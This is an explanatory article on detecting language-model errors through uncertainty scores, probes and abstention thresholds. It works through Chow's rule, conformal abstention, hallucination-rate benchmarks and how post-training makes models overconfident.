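If three samples give 25, 25 and 40 with stated confidences of 90%, 80% and 70%, the score for 25 is (90 + 80) ÷ (90 + 80 + 70), or 0.71. But if all three samples give the same answer, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the score is 1 even if the model states only 50% confidence each time. When a model repeats the same error, the score therefore leaves out any doubt the model stated.

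Asking a model to predict beforehand whether it can answer a question correctly doesn't solve the problem either. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* that prompting alone did not reliably show which questions a model could solve, though training it to make these predictions helped.

### More confidence in the same answer when it is the model's own

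Stated confidence and P(True) both depend on who appears to have written the answer. Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that a base model gets no explicit information about whether it wrote a piece of text. Chat models get more, because their input marks which messages come from the user and which from the assistant.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested the effect of those marks on six open-weight chat models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They then measured the model's confidence in the answer using P(True), a stated percentage, or a choice from seven verbal labels ranging from "very low" to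 "very high".

The models were more confident in answers presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. They also ran the comparison on other tasks and on GPT-5.2. These are the average increases in confidence, in percentage points:

| Test | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without answer options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
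| GSM8K word problems | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. On MMLU, presenting an answer as the model's own raised its stated confidence by 35 percentage points for Qwen3-30B and by less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

The MMLU test used all four options in turn, so it measures the effect of presenting an answer as the model's own, whether or not the model would have chosen it. The prompt for a stated percentage also referred to "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so the position of the answer may not explain the whole gap.

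Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, would shift confidence in the opposite direction. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly trusts its own output, assuming it would have answered differently if it had been unsure.

Their remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This requires no training, and on MMLU it lowered the average ECE by 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for verbal labels. It reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. Only one of a question's four options can be correct, so the model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and still to between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

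The remedy's value for detecting errors is less clear. Lowering every score by the same amount would improve calibration without changing the ranking, and the experiment reports calibration and Brier scores but not AUROC. One group of wrong answers scored up to 60% when attributed to the model but close to zero when attributed to the user, which is some evidence of a real gain. The change is probably worth adopting for self-evaluation anyway, because it takes almost no effort.

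### Stated confidence in newer models

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, became a well-known example of overconfidence in 2025. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89% on it and early reasoning models had errors above 70%, according to BestHub's *Why Leading AI Models Flunk the New ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ Benchmark*. Those figures mostly reflect how hard the questions were, because when a model gets almost everything wrong, its calibration error is roughly its average confidence. Current models answer far more of the questions correctly, so those figures no longer describe them.

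*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures and separates right answers from wrong ones. Its test has 2,925 questions, each of which describes a scientist and offers two similar candidates. The description fits both until a final fact rules one out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who held the Gibbs Lectureship and became a foreign member of the Royal Society but never won a Nobel Prize. The candidates are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the last detail excludes Einstein.

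Hu and colleagues tested four models without web search, each at two levels of reasoning, and recorded their stated confidence. The version of GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025. In the table, all figures are percentages, and the overall confidence follows from the error rates and the two averages that Hu and colleagues report:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence overall | When right | When wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
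| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 88 | 90 | 91 | 84 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 90 | 90 | 91 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 76 | 70 | 72 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 94 | 87 | 88 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 98 | 97 | 97 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 97 | 99 | 99 | 93 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 63 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 89 | 92 | 93 | 86 |

Most of these models are not grossly overconfident on average. GPT-5.2's overall confidence is within two points of its accuracy, and Claude's is below its accuracy at both settings. But GPT-5.2's average confidence on wrong answers is still more than 80%, which gives a user who sees it little reason to doubt the answer.

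Average confidence was lower on wrong answers in seven of the eight settings, by 6 to 21 points. In the eighth, DeepSeek without reasoning, it was the same for right and wrong answers. Hu and colleagues conclude that self-reported confidence does not reliably separate right from wrong answers across model families. The averages don't show how much confidence on right and wrong answers overlaps, so filtering by confidence may still be somewhat useful where the gap is wider.

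More reasoning did not make the remaining errors easier to detect from confidence. Average confidence in wrong answers rose by 12 points for Claude and 16 for Gemini, changed little for DeepSeek and fell slightly for GPT-5.2. The Gemini figures are based on fewer than 100 errors per setting, and Gemini also helped to write the questions. All the questions are designed to lead a model to the wrong candidate, so confidence may be a better guide to errors on ordinary questions. However, confidence still clusters at the top of the scale in newer models, as the audit of six labs found for GPT-5.6-sol.

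### Probes: reading the hidden state

A model's internal states may contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in its answers. Each layer of the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The model converts the final hidden state into token probabilities, which are then sampled to produce answers with particular meanings. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that each step can discard information. It gives the example of a mathematics question on which samples from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters agree on a wrong answer, while the model's hidden state lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. This is a single example from a small model, but it shows how an error that sampling misses could still be detectable.

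A probe reads the hidden state directly. To build one, researchers collect a model's answers to many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the answer. They then fit a simple classifier, usually logistic regression:

P(wrong) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. The probability of an error is 0.5 when w·h + b is 0 and 0.88 when it is 2. Once the weights are fitted, scoring a new answer takes almost no computation.

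Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of internal signal on five models and seven datasets. On familiar questions, complicated probes did little better than simple linear probes on hidden states or on attention, the weight the model gives to earlier tokens. About 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough to train a useful probe, and more labels brought only modest gains.

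Probes did better when a language model labeled the training answers as correct or incorrect than when a program labeled them by word overlap with a reference answer. Prompting for a one-sentence explanation instead of a direct answer generally made errors harder to detect, although it did not make the answers less accurate.

Probes do much worse on unfamiliar questions. Srey and colleagues found that a probe's performance dropped clearly on a different dataset with the same type of question, and dropped further when the type of question also changed. The drop was generally larger for more powerful probes, probably because they learned patterns specific to the training data. It was smaller for some of the more compressed signals, including the probabilities of the top ten tokens.

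Kadavath and colleagues found the same weakness in 2022 with a related method, P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, with an added output, to predict the share that would be right. Unlike training an ordinary probe, this changed the whole network. AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on Python programming, 0.62 on word problems and 0.61 on story completion. After training on all of these tasks except word problems, AUROC rose to 0.88 on programming, 0.85 on story completion and 0.75 on word problems.

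One likely reason is that a probe can learn a shortcut. If a model is bad at chemistry, a probe can do well on the training data by recognising chemistry questions, which doesn't help on a history test. Kadavath and colleagues raise a similar concern, that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general instead of what the particular model knows.

### Semantic entropy probes

Semantic entropy probes do not need correct answers for training because they predict semantic entropy. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each training question, calculated their semantic entropy, and split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups. They then trained a linear probe to predict a question's group from the hidden state of a single greedy answer. The ten samples are needed only during training.

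The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They worked nearly as well on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Kossen and colleagues also gave Llama 2 passages containing the answers to its trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The entropy predicted by the probe fell too, although the probe had been trained only on questions without passages.

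On familiar datasets, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as accuracy probes, which learn from right and wrong labels. On new datasets they did better, by 8 to 11 AUROC points for short answers and 2 to 6 for longer ones. They still did worse than methods that sample ten answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to read from the hidden state because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it.

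A probe trained to predict entropy also tends to miss the errors that entropy misses. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all ten training samples, the entropy is zero, and the question is grouped with those the model reliably gets right. A probe that predicted entropy perfectly would therefore miss every consistent error. An imperfect probe might catch a few if their hidden states happen to resemble those of uncertain answers, but it isn't trained to do so.

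Yes-or-no questions make this worse because they allow few different answers, so their entropy tends to be low. Kossen and colleagues suspect that one probe scored well on a biomedical dataset largely by recognising such questions. A probe that did this would rate the question about 3691 as safe because of its form. An accuracy probe could learn to recognise similar errors if its training data labelled that answer as wrong, but someone would first have to check whether 3691 is prime.

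## Refusing to answer above an uncertainty threshold

An uncertainty score prevents errors only if a system acts on it. In selective prediction, the system answers when the score is below a threshold and abstains otherwise, for example by replying "I don't know". Warning the user or searching for better evidence, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest, can be more useful than just abstaining. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

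### Chow's rule

Engineers worked on when a system should refuse to answer before language models existed. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for deciding when a pattern recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

For question answering, suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is:

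p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

Answering beats abstaining only if this is above zero, which means:

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains (L = 1), the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. At L = 4 the threshold is 80%, and at L = 9 it is 90%. At L = 0 the threshold is zero, so the system should always guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks are scored this way.

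The rule often appears in terms of costs instead. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of rejecting at c, so the system predicts only when its confidence is above 1 − c. This agrees with the points version because, compared with a right answer, abstaining gives up 1 point and a wrong answer gives up 1 + L, which makes c equal to 1/(1 + L) and 1 − c equal to L/(1 + L). With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and the system answers whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A score used for abstention therefore only has to put each answer on the correct side of the threshold, and it doesn't have to be calibrated everywhere.

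The threshold rises if the system has a useful fallback when it abstains. If it sends those questions to a search that is worth r points on average, it should answer directly only if p > (L + r)/(1 + L). With L = 4, a search worth r = 0.5 raises the threshold from 80% to 90%.

All of this assumes that p is the real probability of being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class of input and found advantages when classifying remote-sensing images. A question-answering system could similarly use a stricter threshold for subjects in which its model is overconfident, but someone would first have to grade enough answers in each subject to identify them.

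### A thousand questions

A numerical example shows the effect of consistent errors. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and a detector samples several answers to each and checks whether they all have the same meaning. When the meanings differ, the system gives the most common answer.

| | Same answer in every sample | Answer varies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
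| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

If the system answers all 1,000 questions, 200 answers are wrong, an error rate of 20%. If it abstains whenever the samples vary, it gives 750 answers, of which 50 are wrong, so the error rate falls to 6.7%, but it also withholds 100 right answers. The 50 errors that users still see are all consistent across samples, compared with a quarter of the original 200.

A stricter threshold cannot reduce the error rate any further, because all 750 remaining answers have the same score. The error floor is therefore:

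floor = consistent errors ÷ (consistent errors + right answers given in every sample)

A more detailed score can recover some of the lost right answers, though it doesn't lower the floor. Suppose 75 of the 250 varying questions vary only slightly, and the model gets 60 of those right. If the system could use the score to identify these questions and answer them too, it would give 825 answers with 65 errors, an error rate of 7.9%. If it instead answered 75 varying questions chosen at random, the error rate would be 11.5%.

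The floor depends on how the detector samples. If a lower temperature made 50 of the varying right answers and 50 of the varying wrong ones unanimous, the model's overall error rate would still be 20%, but the detector would accept 850 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the floor would be 11.8%.

Applying Chow's rule to the example requires a probability for each group. Unanimous answers are right 700 times in 750, or 93.3% of the time, and varying ones 100 times in 250, or 40%. The rule recommends answering the varying questions only if L is below 2/3, and the unanimous ones only if L is below 14. These are the total scores for different values of L:

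| Loss for a wrong answer (L) | Answer everything | Answer only if unanimous | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 700 | 675 | 0 |
| 1 | 600 | 650 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 14 | −2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | −3,200 | −300 | 0 |

A perfect detector would score 800 in every row. When the penalty for a wrong answer is moderate, filtering by agreement gives much of the possible benefit. Once the penalty is more than 14 times the reward for a right answer, the 50 consistent errors outweigh the 700 right answers, and the system would score higher by never answering.

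A system that treated unanimous agreement as 100% confidence would miss this and answer however large L was, losing 300 points at L = 20. Chow showed that an ideal system's error rate can be calculated from how often it rejects inputs, without grading its answers. Here, that calculation would give an error rate of zero among unanimous answers, and only grading a sample of them would show that the rate is 6.7%.

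Using a search to answer the held-back questions doesn't help with these errors either. With L = 4 and a search worth 0.5 points, the threshold is 90%, and unanimous answers are above it because they are correct 93.3% of the time. The system would search for the 250 questions whose answers vary and give the 50 consistent errors unchecked.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage across all thresholds. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Farquhar and colleagues plot the same information as rejection accuracy, the accuracy on the questions that remain after the system rejects the most suspect ones. Rejection accuracy equals one minus selective risk.

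Where questions have the same score, the table below assumes that the system picks among them at random:

| Coverage | Answers given | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Rejection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 900 | 140 | 15.6% | 84.4% |
| 80% | 800 | 80 | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 75% | 750 | 50 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 33 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 25% | 250 | 17 | 6.7% | 93.3% |

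Selective risk falls steadily until the system has rejected every question whose answers vary, then stays flat. A flat stretch at low coverage suggests that the score cannot separate correct from incorrect answers among those with the lowest uncertainty. With a perfect detector, risk would reach zero at 80% coverage.

Farquhar and colleagues compare detectors with one number, the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC). In the example, the detector's AURAC is 0.915, compared with 0.979 for a perfect detector and 0.80 for one that rejects questions at random. AURAC depends heavily on the model's accuracy before any questions are rejected. If a model gets 95% of its answers right, even a detector that rejects questions at random would have an AURAC of 0.95, higher than the 0.915 here. AURAC is therefore only suitable for comparing detectors on the same set of answers.

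The curve also helps when nobody can put a value on L. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out that the cost of rejecting can be hard to define, for example when it is in different units from the cost of an error. In a hospital, rejecting a question might cost ten minutes of a doctor's time, while a wrong answer might injure a patient. One can instead fix one side of the trade-off and optimise the other, and *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) describes both ways of doing this:

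- Set a minimum accuracy and answer as many questions as possible. In the example, a minimum of 90% allows 80% coverage.
- Set a minimum coverage and make the answers as accurate as possible. A minimum of 90% coverage allows an accuracy of 84.4%.

Consistent errors can make a minimum accuracy impossible to reach. If the operator in the example requires 95%, no point on the curve qualifies.

### The same detector by AUROC

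AUROC makes the detector in the example look good. The detector assigns only two scores, "varies" and "unanimous", so a right and a wrong answer often tie, and AUROC counts each tie as half a correct ranking. It compares each wrong answer with all 800 right ones, of which 700 are unanimous and 100 vary.

A varying error scores as more suspect than the 700 unanimous right answers and ties with the 100 varying ones:

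(700 × 1 + 100 × 0.5) ÷ 800 = 0.94

A consistent error ties with the 700 unanimous right answers and scores as less suspect than the 100 varying ones:

(700 × 0.5 + 100 × 0) ÷ 800 = 0.44

The overall AUROC is the average of the unrounded values, weighted by the number of errors of each type:

(150 × 0.9375 + 50 × 0.4375) ÷ 200 = 0.81

The detector does worse than chance at separating consistent errors from right answers. A consistent error has the lowest possible score, so it can tie with a right answer but never score higher. If the samples for all 800 right answers were unanimous, every comparison would be a tie and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. Each right answer whose samples disagree lowers the AUROC, because it scores higher than the consistent errors. This holds for any score based only on disagreement between samples, however finely it measures that disagreement.

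The overall figure of 0.81 hides this weakness, and it is slightly higher than the average that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy.

### Conformal abstention

So far the thresholds have come from counting errors in one set of graded questions. A threshold that looks safe on those questions may be less safe on new ones because of chance in which questions were graded. Conformal methods account for this chance variation and provide a mathematical guarantee. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies them to language models that can decline to answer.

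The operator chooses a target α, the highest acceptable rate of wrong answers, and collects n questions with reference answers. A standard way of setting the threshold, called conformal risk control, then works as follows:

1. The model answers all n questions, and the detector scores each answer.
2. A program grades each answer by comparing it with the reference answer.
3. For each possible threshold, the program counts how many wrong answers the system would have given.
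4. The system adopts the loosest threshold that satisfies the following condition:

(wrong answers given + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen question as one the system will get wrong. If that question comes from the same source as the graded ones, it is no more likely to be difficult than any of them, so the chance that the system answers it wrongly is at most α, averaged over new questions and over the possible sets of graded questions. This guarantee holds even if the score is uncalibrated or useless, but with a poor score the system has to abstain more often to meet it.

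Suppose the 1,000 questions are the graded set and α is 10%. Answering every question gives 201/1,001, or 20.1%, which is above α. Answering only when the samples are unanimous gives 51/1,001, or 5.1%, which is below α, so the system adopts that threshold.

This procedure adjusts only the decision to abstain and doesn't change the model's answers. The guarantee also depends on the test for whether an answer matches the reference. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a similarity score with a cutoff, which they also set with a conformal method. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) shows how to set both thresholds together from a single graded set.

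The method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues reliably kept the rate of wrong answers within its bound on several question-answering datasets. On Temporal Sequences, a dataset with long responses, it abstained considerably less often than baselines that used token probabilities. On TriviaQA, which has short answers, it performed about the same as those baselines.

The guarantee in the formula covers wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. In the example that share is 5%, but 6.7% of the answers users receive are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) provides a guarantee on the probability that an answer is correct given that the system gave one, and another on how often the system answers. Averaged over six datasets, 75.0% of the method's answers were correct, the best result among the methods compared. A quarter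 of the answers were still wrong, so a system can meet this kind of guarantee and still be too unreliable for many uses.

### What an average guarantee leaves unprotected

A guarantee on the average error rate allows much higher rates on particular topics. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 questions are about drug doses and 800 are about other things. The system answers three-quarters of each group, with these results:

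| Topic | Answers given | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 150 | 30 | 20.0% |
| Everything else | 600 | 20 | 3.3% |
| Total | 750 | 50 | 6.7% |

A system can meet a 10% error target on average and still get one in five answers about drug doses wrong. An operator could collect a graded set of answers for each topic and set separate thresholds, much as Fumera and colleagues proposed for classes of image, but would have to know in advance which topics matter. If the errors about drug doses are consistent, any threshold strict enough to remove them also removes every correct answer about drug doses.

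The guarantee also depends on new questions coming from the same source as the graded ones. Suppose the operator moves the system to a pharmacy, where half of all questions are about drug doses. The model, the detector, the threshold and the error rate on each topic stay the same, but the error rate among answers is now the average of 20% and 3.3%, or 11.7%. Wrong answers rise from 5% to 8.8% of all questions, so a system that had met a 6% target would now miss it. The operator couldn't detect the problem from the uncertainty scores, since the system would still answer 75% of questions.

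If the target α is below the error floor, the system can meet the guarantee only by refusing every question. With α at 4% in the original example, answering only the unanimous questions still gives an error rate of 5.1%, and the next stricter threshold rejects everything.

The operator could avoid refusing every question by answering a random subset of the unanimous ones. Answering 78% of them would give about 39 wrong answers in 1,000 questions, which meets the 4% target. But 6.7% of the answers given would still be wrong, so random refusal doesn't help if the target applies only to the answers given. In that case, the only valid policy for any target below 6.7% is to abstain almost always. To do better, the operator needs a different score that can distinguish the 50 consistent errors from the 700 right answers.

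### How often current models abstain

Most people use a model without any external detector, so whether it abstains depends on its own behaviour. Developers publish little about calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no reported calibration in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

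Independent benchmarks fill part of the gap. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in which a model may decline to answer. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. A right answer adds to the score, a wrong answer subtracts the same amount and declining adds nothing, so L in Chow's rule is 1.

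The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines it as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. The system in the 1,000-question example gives 50 wrong answers and declines 250 questions, so its hallucination rate is 50/300, or 16.7%, while its selective risk is 6.7%. A model that never declined and never gave a partly right answer would have a hallucination rate of 100%, even if it made only one mistake.

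Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives figures for late October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were both at 50%. The published accuracies and net scores make it possible to estimate the error rates of three of these models, leaving out partly right answers:

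| Model | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |

The best model depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. Claude Opus 5.5 gets the most questions right, so it leads at L = 0, but about one in five of its answers is wrong. At L = 1, as in the benchmark, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Gemini 4 Argon at 46. At L = 9, the scores would be about 29 for Gemini 4 Argon, 16 for Gemini 4 Carbon and −90 for Claude Opus 5.5.

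Newer models don't always abstain more. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same benchmark, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so it has wide knowledge but a strong tendency to guess when it lacks the answer.

Models that differ in this way can still have similar net scores. In September, on an earlier set of questions, Gemini 4 Argon scored 42 and GPT-6 Astra scored 43. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows that GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly with a hallucination rate of 51%, while Gemini 4 Argon answered 50% correctly with a rate of 15%. GPT-6 Astra therefore gave wrong answers to about 19% of all questions, compared with 7 or 8% for Gemini 4 Argon.

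A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining questions it would have got right, so a low rate doesn't prove that the model is good at recognising its own errors. Gemini 4 Carbon answers ten percentage points more of the questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon, and the published figures don't show how much of that gap comes from Argon declining questions it would have got right. They also don't show how many of the wrong answers would change if the model were asked again. Those are the errors a sampling detector could catch, and they may be a large share of the wrong answers from models that guess as often as GPT-6.2 Astra.

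## How post-training makes models overconfident and what can be repaired

Training affects how often a model's wrong answer changes when someone repeats the question. A base model, trained only to predict text, usually assigns its answers probabilities close to how often they are right. Post-training tends to push those probabilities towards certainty. Part of this shift is only a change of scale, which anyone with a set of graded answers can reverse. The rest matters more for detection, because it removes the disagreement between samples that many detectors measure.

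### Why base models come out calibrated

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its cross-entropy loss. For each token of real text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token, so the loss is large when p is small.

Suppose that on a large group of questions, a base model gives its leading answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Counting all other answers as one alternative, its average loss is:

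−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

If the model gave the leading answer 60% instead, the loss would be lower:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673

Training consists of changes that lower the loss, so a model that could easily make this change would already have made it.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) formalize this argument by proving that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, without a full proof, that real training finds such adjustments. This assumption is fairly weak, since it requires only that training makes easy improvements.

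A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" a less likely answer, it has to shift probability from the first token onwards, whether the sentence will begin with "Paris" or "The capital of France". It can do this only if its internal state already contains an estimate of how likely it is to answer "Paris", though not necessarily of whether that answer is correct.

The argument therefore applies to base models that answer directly. It is no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards, which doesn't minimise this loss, or when a model has to reason at length before answering.

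Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions and two of math problems. For each question, they drew 50 answers at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Sampling detectors use the same agreement score. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models were as well calibrated as large ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

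Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to see which stage of post-training harms calibration. The first was the base model. The second had also gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example replies using the same loss as pretraining. The third had then gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the one that people or another model preferred. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is only one small model family, but the result fits the theory, which predicts miscalibration when the loss changes, not simply when training continues.

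Reasoning step by step through mathematics problems made base models underconfident. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, the most common sampled answer was almost always right, but it often had only a weak lead over the others. If an answer has 60% of the samples and such answers are right 98% of the time, the model is underconfident by 38 percentage points. A detector that required 80% agreement would then withhold many correct answers. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on harder problems.

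Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to predict its own final answer before reasoning. They trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration was poor where the add-ons predicted poorly, which was mostly when the model reasoned before answering.

A calibrated model can still make many mistakes. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on base models' error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. These errors are relatively easy to detect by sampling because the dates will vary. Post-training can remove that variation without teaching the model the correct date.

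### How post-training pushes answers towards certainty

GPT-4 was an early example. A chart in OpenAI's 2023 technical report, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, shows that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and clearly less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made a similar comparison with six newer open models. They measured the probability each model gave to the four option letters on MMLU, and tested the post-trained versions both with and without the chat template, the formatting that separates a user's messages from the assistant's. These are the ECEs:

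| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat template | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22, while accuracy rose by about five percentage points. Most of the increase in ECE came from post-training itself. The chat template added only about 0.03, although it also makes a model more confident in answers presented as its own.

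Post-training also made P(True), stated percentages and verbal labels less well calibrated in all six models. But even the base models were poorly calibrated when they had to state a percentage, with ECEs between 0.17 and 0.52. The theory doesn't predict that stated percentages will be well calibrated, because it concerns how often a model gives each answer, not the confidence it states in that answer.

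At least three pressures push post-trained models towards certainty.

Post-training makes models overconfident partly by rewarding correct answers. Suppose a model faces many questions on which its first choice is right 60% of the time and its second choice is right the other 40%. Sampling the two in those proportions gives an expected accuracy of 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, while always giving the first choice gives 60%. Cross-entropy loss is lowest at the 60/40 split, but a reward for correctness is highest when the model never gives its second choice.

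*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) describes how common reinforcement learning algorithms make models overconfident. Each update raises the probability of replies that scored better than expected, so even a slight advantage compounds over repeated updates until the favoured reply is close to certain. DPO has a similar effect. It rewards the model for widening the gap between the preferred and rejected replies relative to the starting model, but does not tie a reply's probability to how often that reply is right.

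The second pressure towards overconfidence comes from reward models, which score replies during training in place of human judges. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that Jixuan Leng and colleagues found these models often favour confident replies, whether or not they are correct. A model trained against such a reward learns to sound confident. This is most likely to affect the confidence a model states, while a reward for correct answers directly changes the answer distribution.

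The third pressure is that most tests score "I don't know" as an error. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers who select models by these scores will tend to select ones that guess. Reinforcement learning often creates the same incentive during training, since the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

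Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly with full confidence and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. It scores 70 if it abstains on those 30, and 77.5 on average if it guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target to the instructions of existing benchmarks. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer gains 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses:

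t ÷ (1 − t)

This applies Chow's rule in reverse, deriving the penalty from the threshold. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the paper prints 2. With a penalty of 3, the model that guesses on its 30 uncertain questions would have an expected score of 10, while the one that abstains would still get 70.

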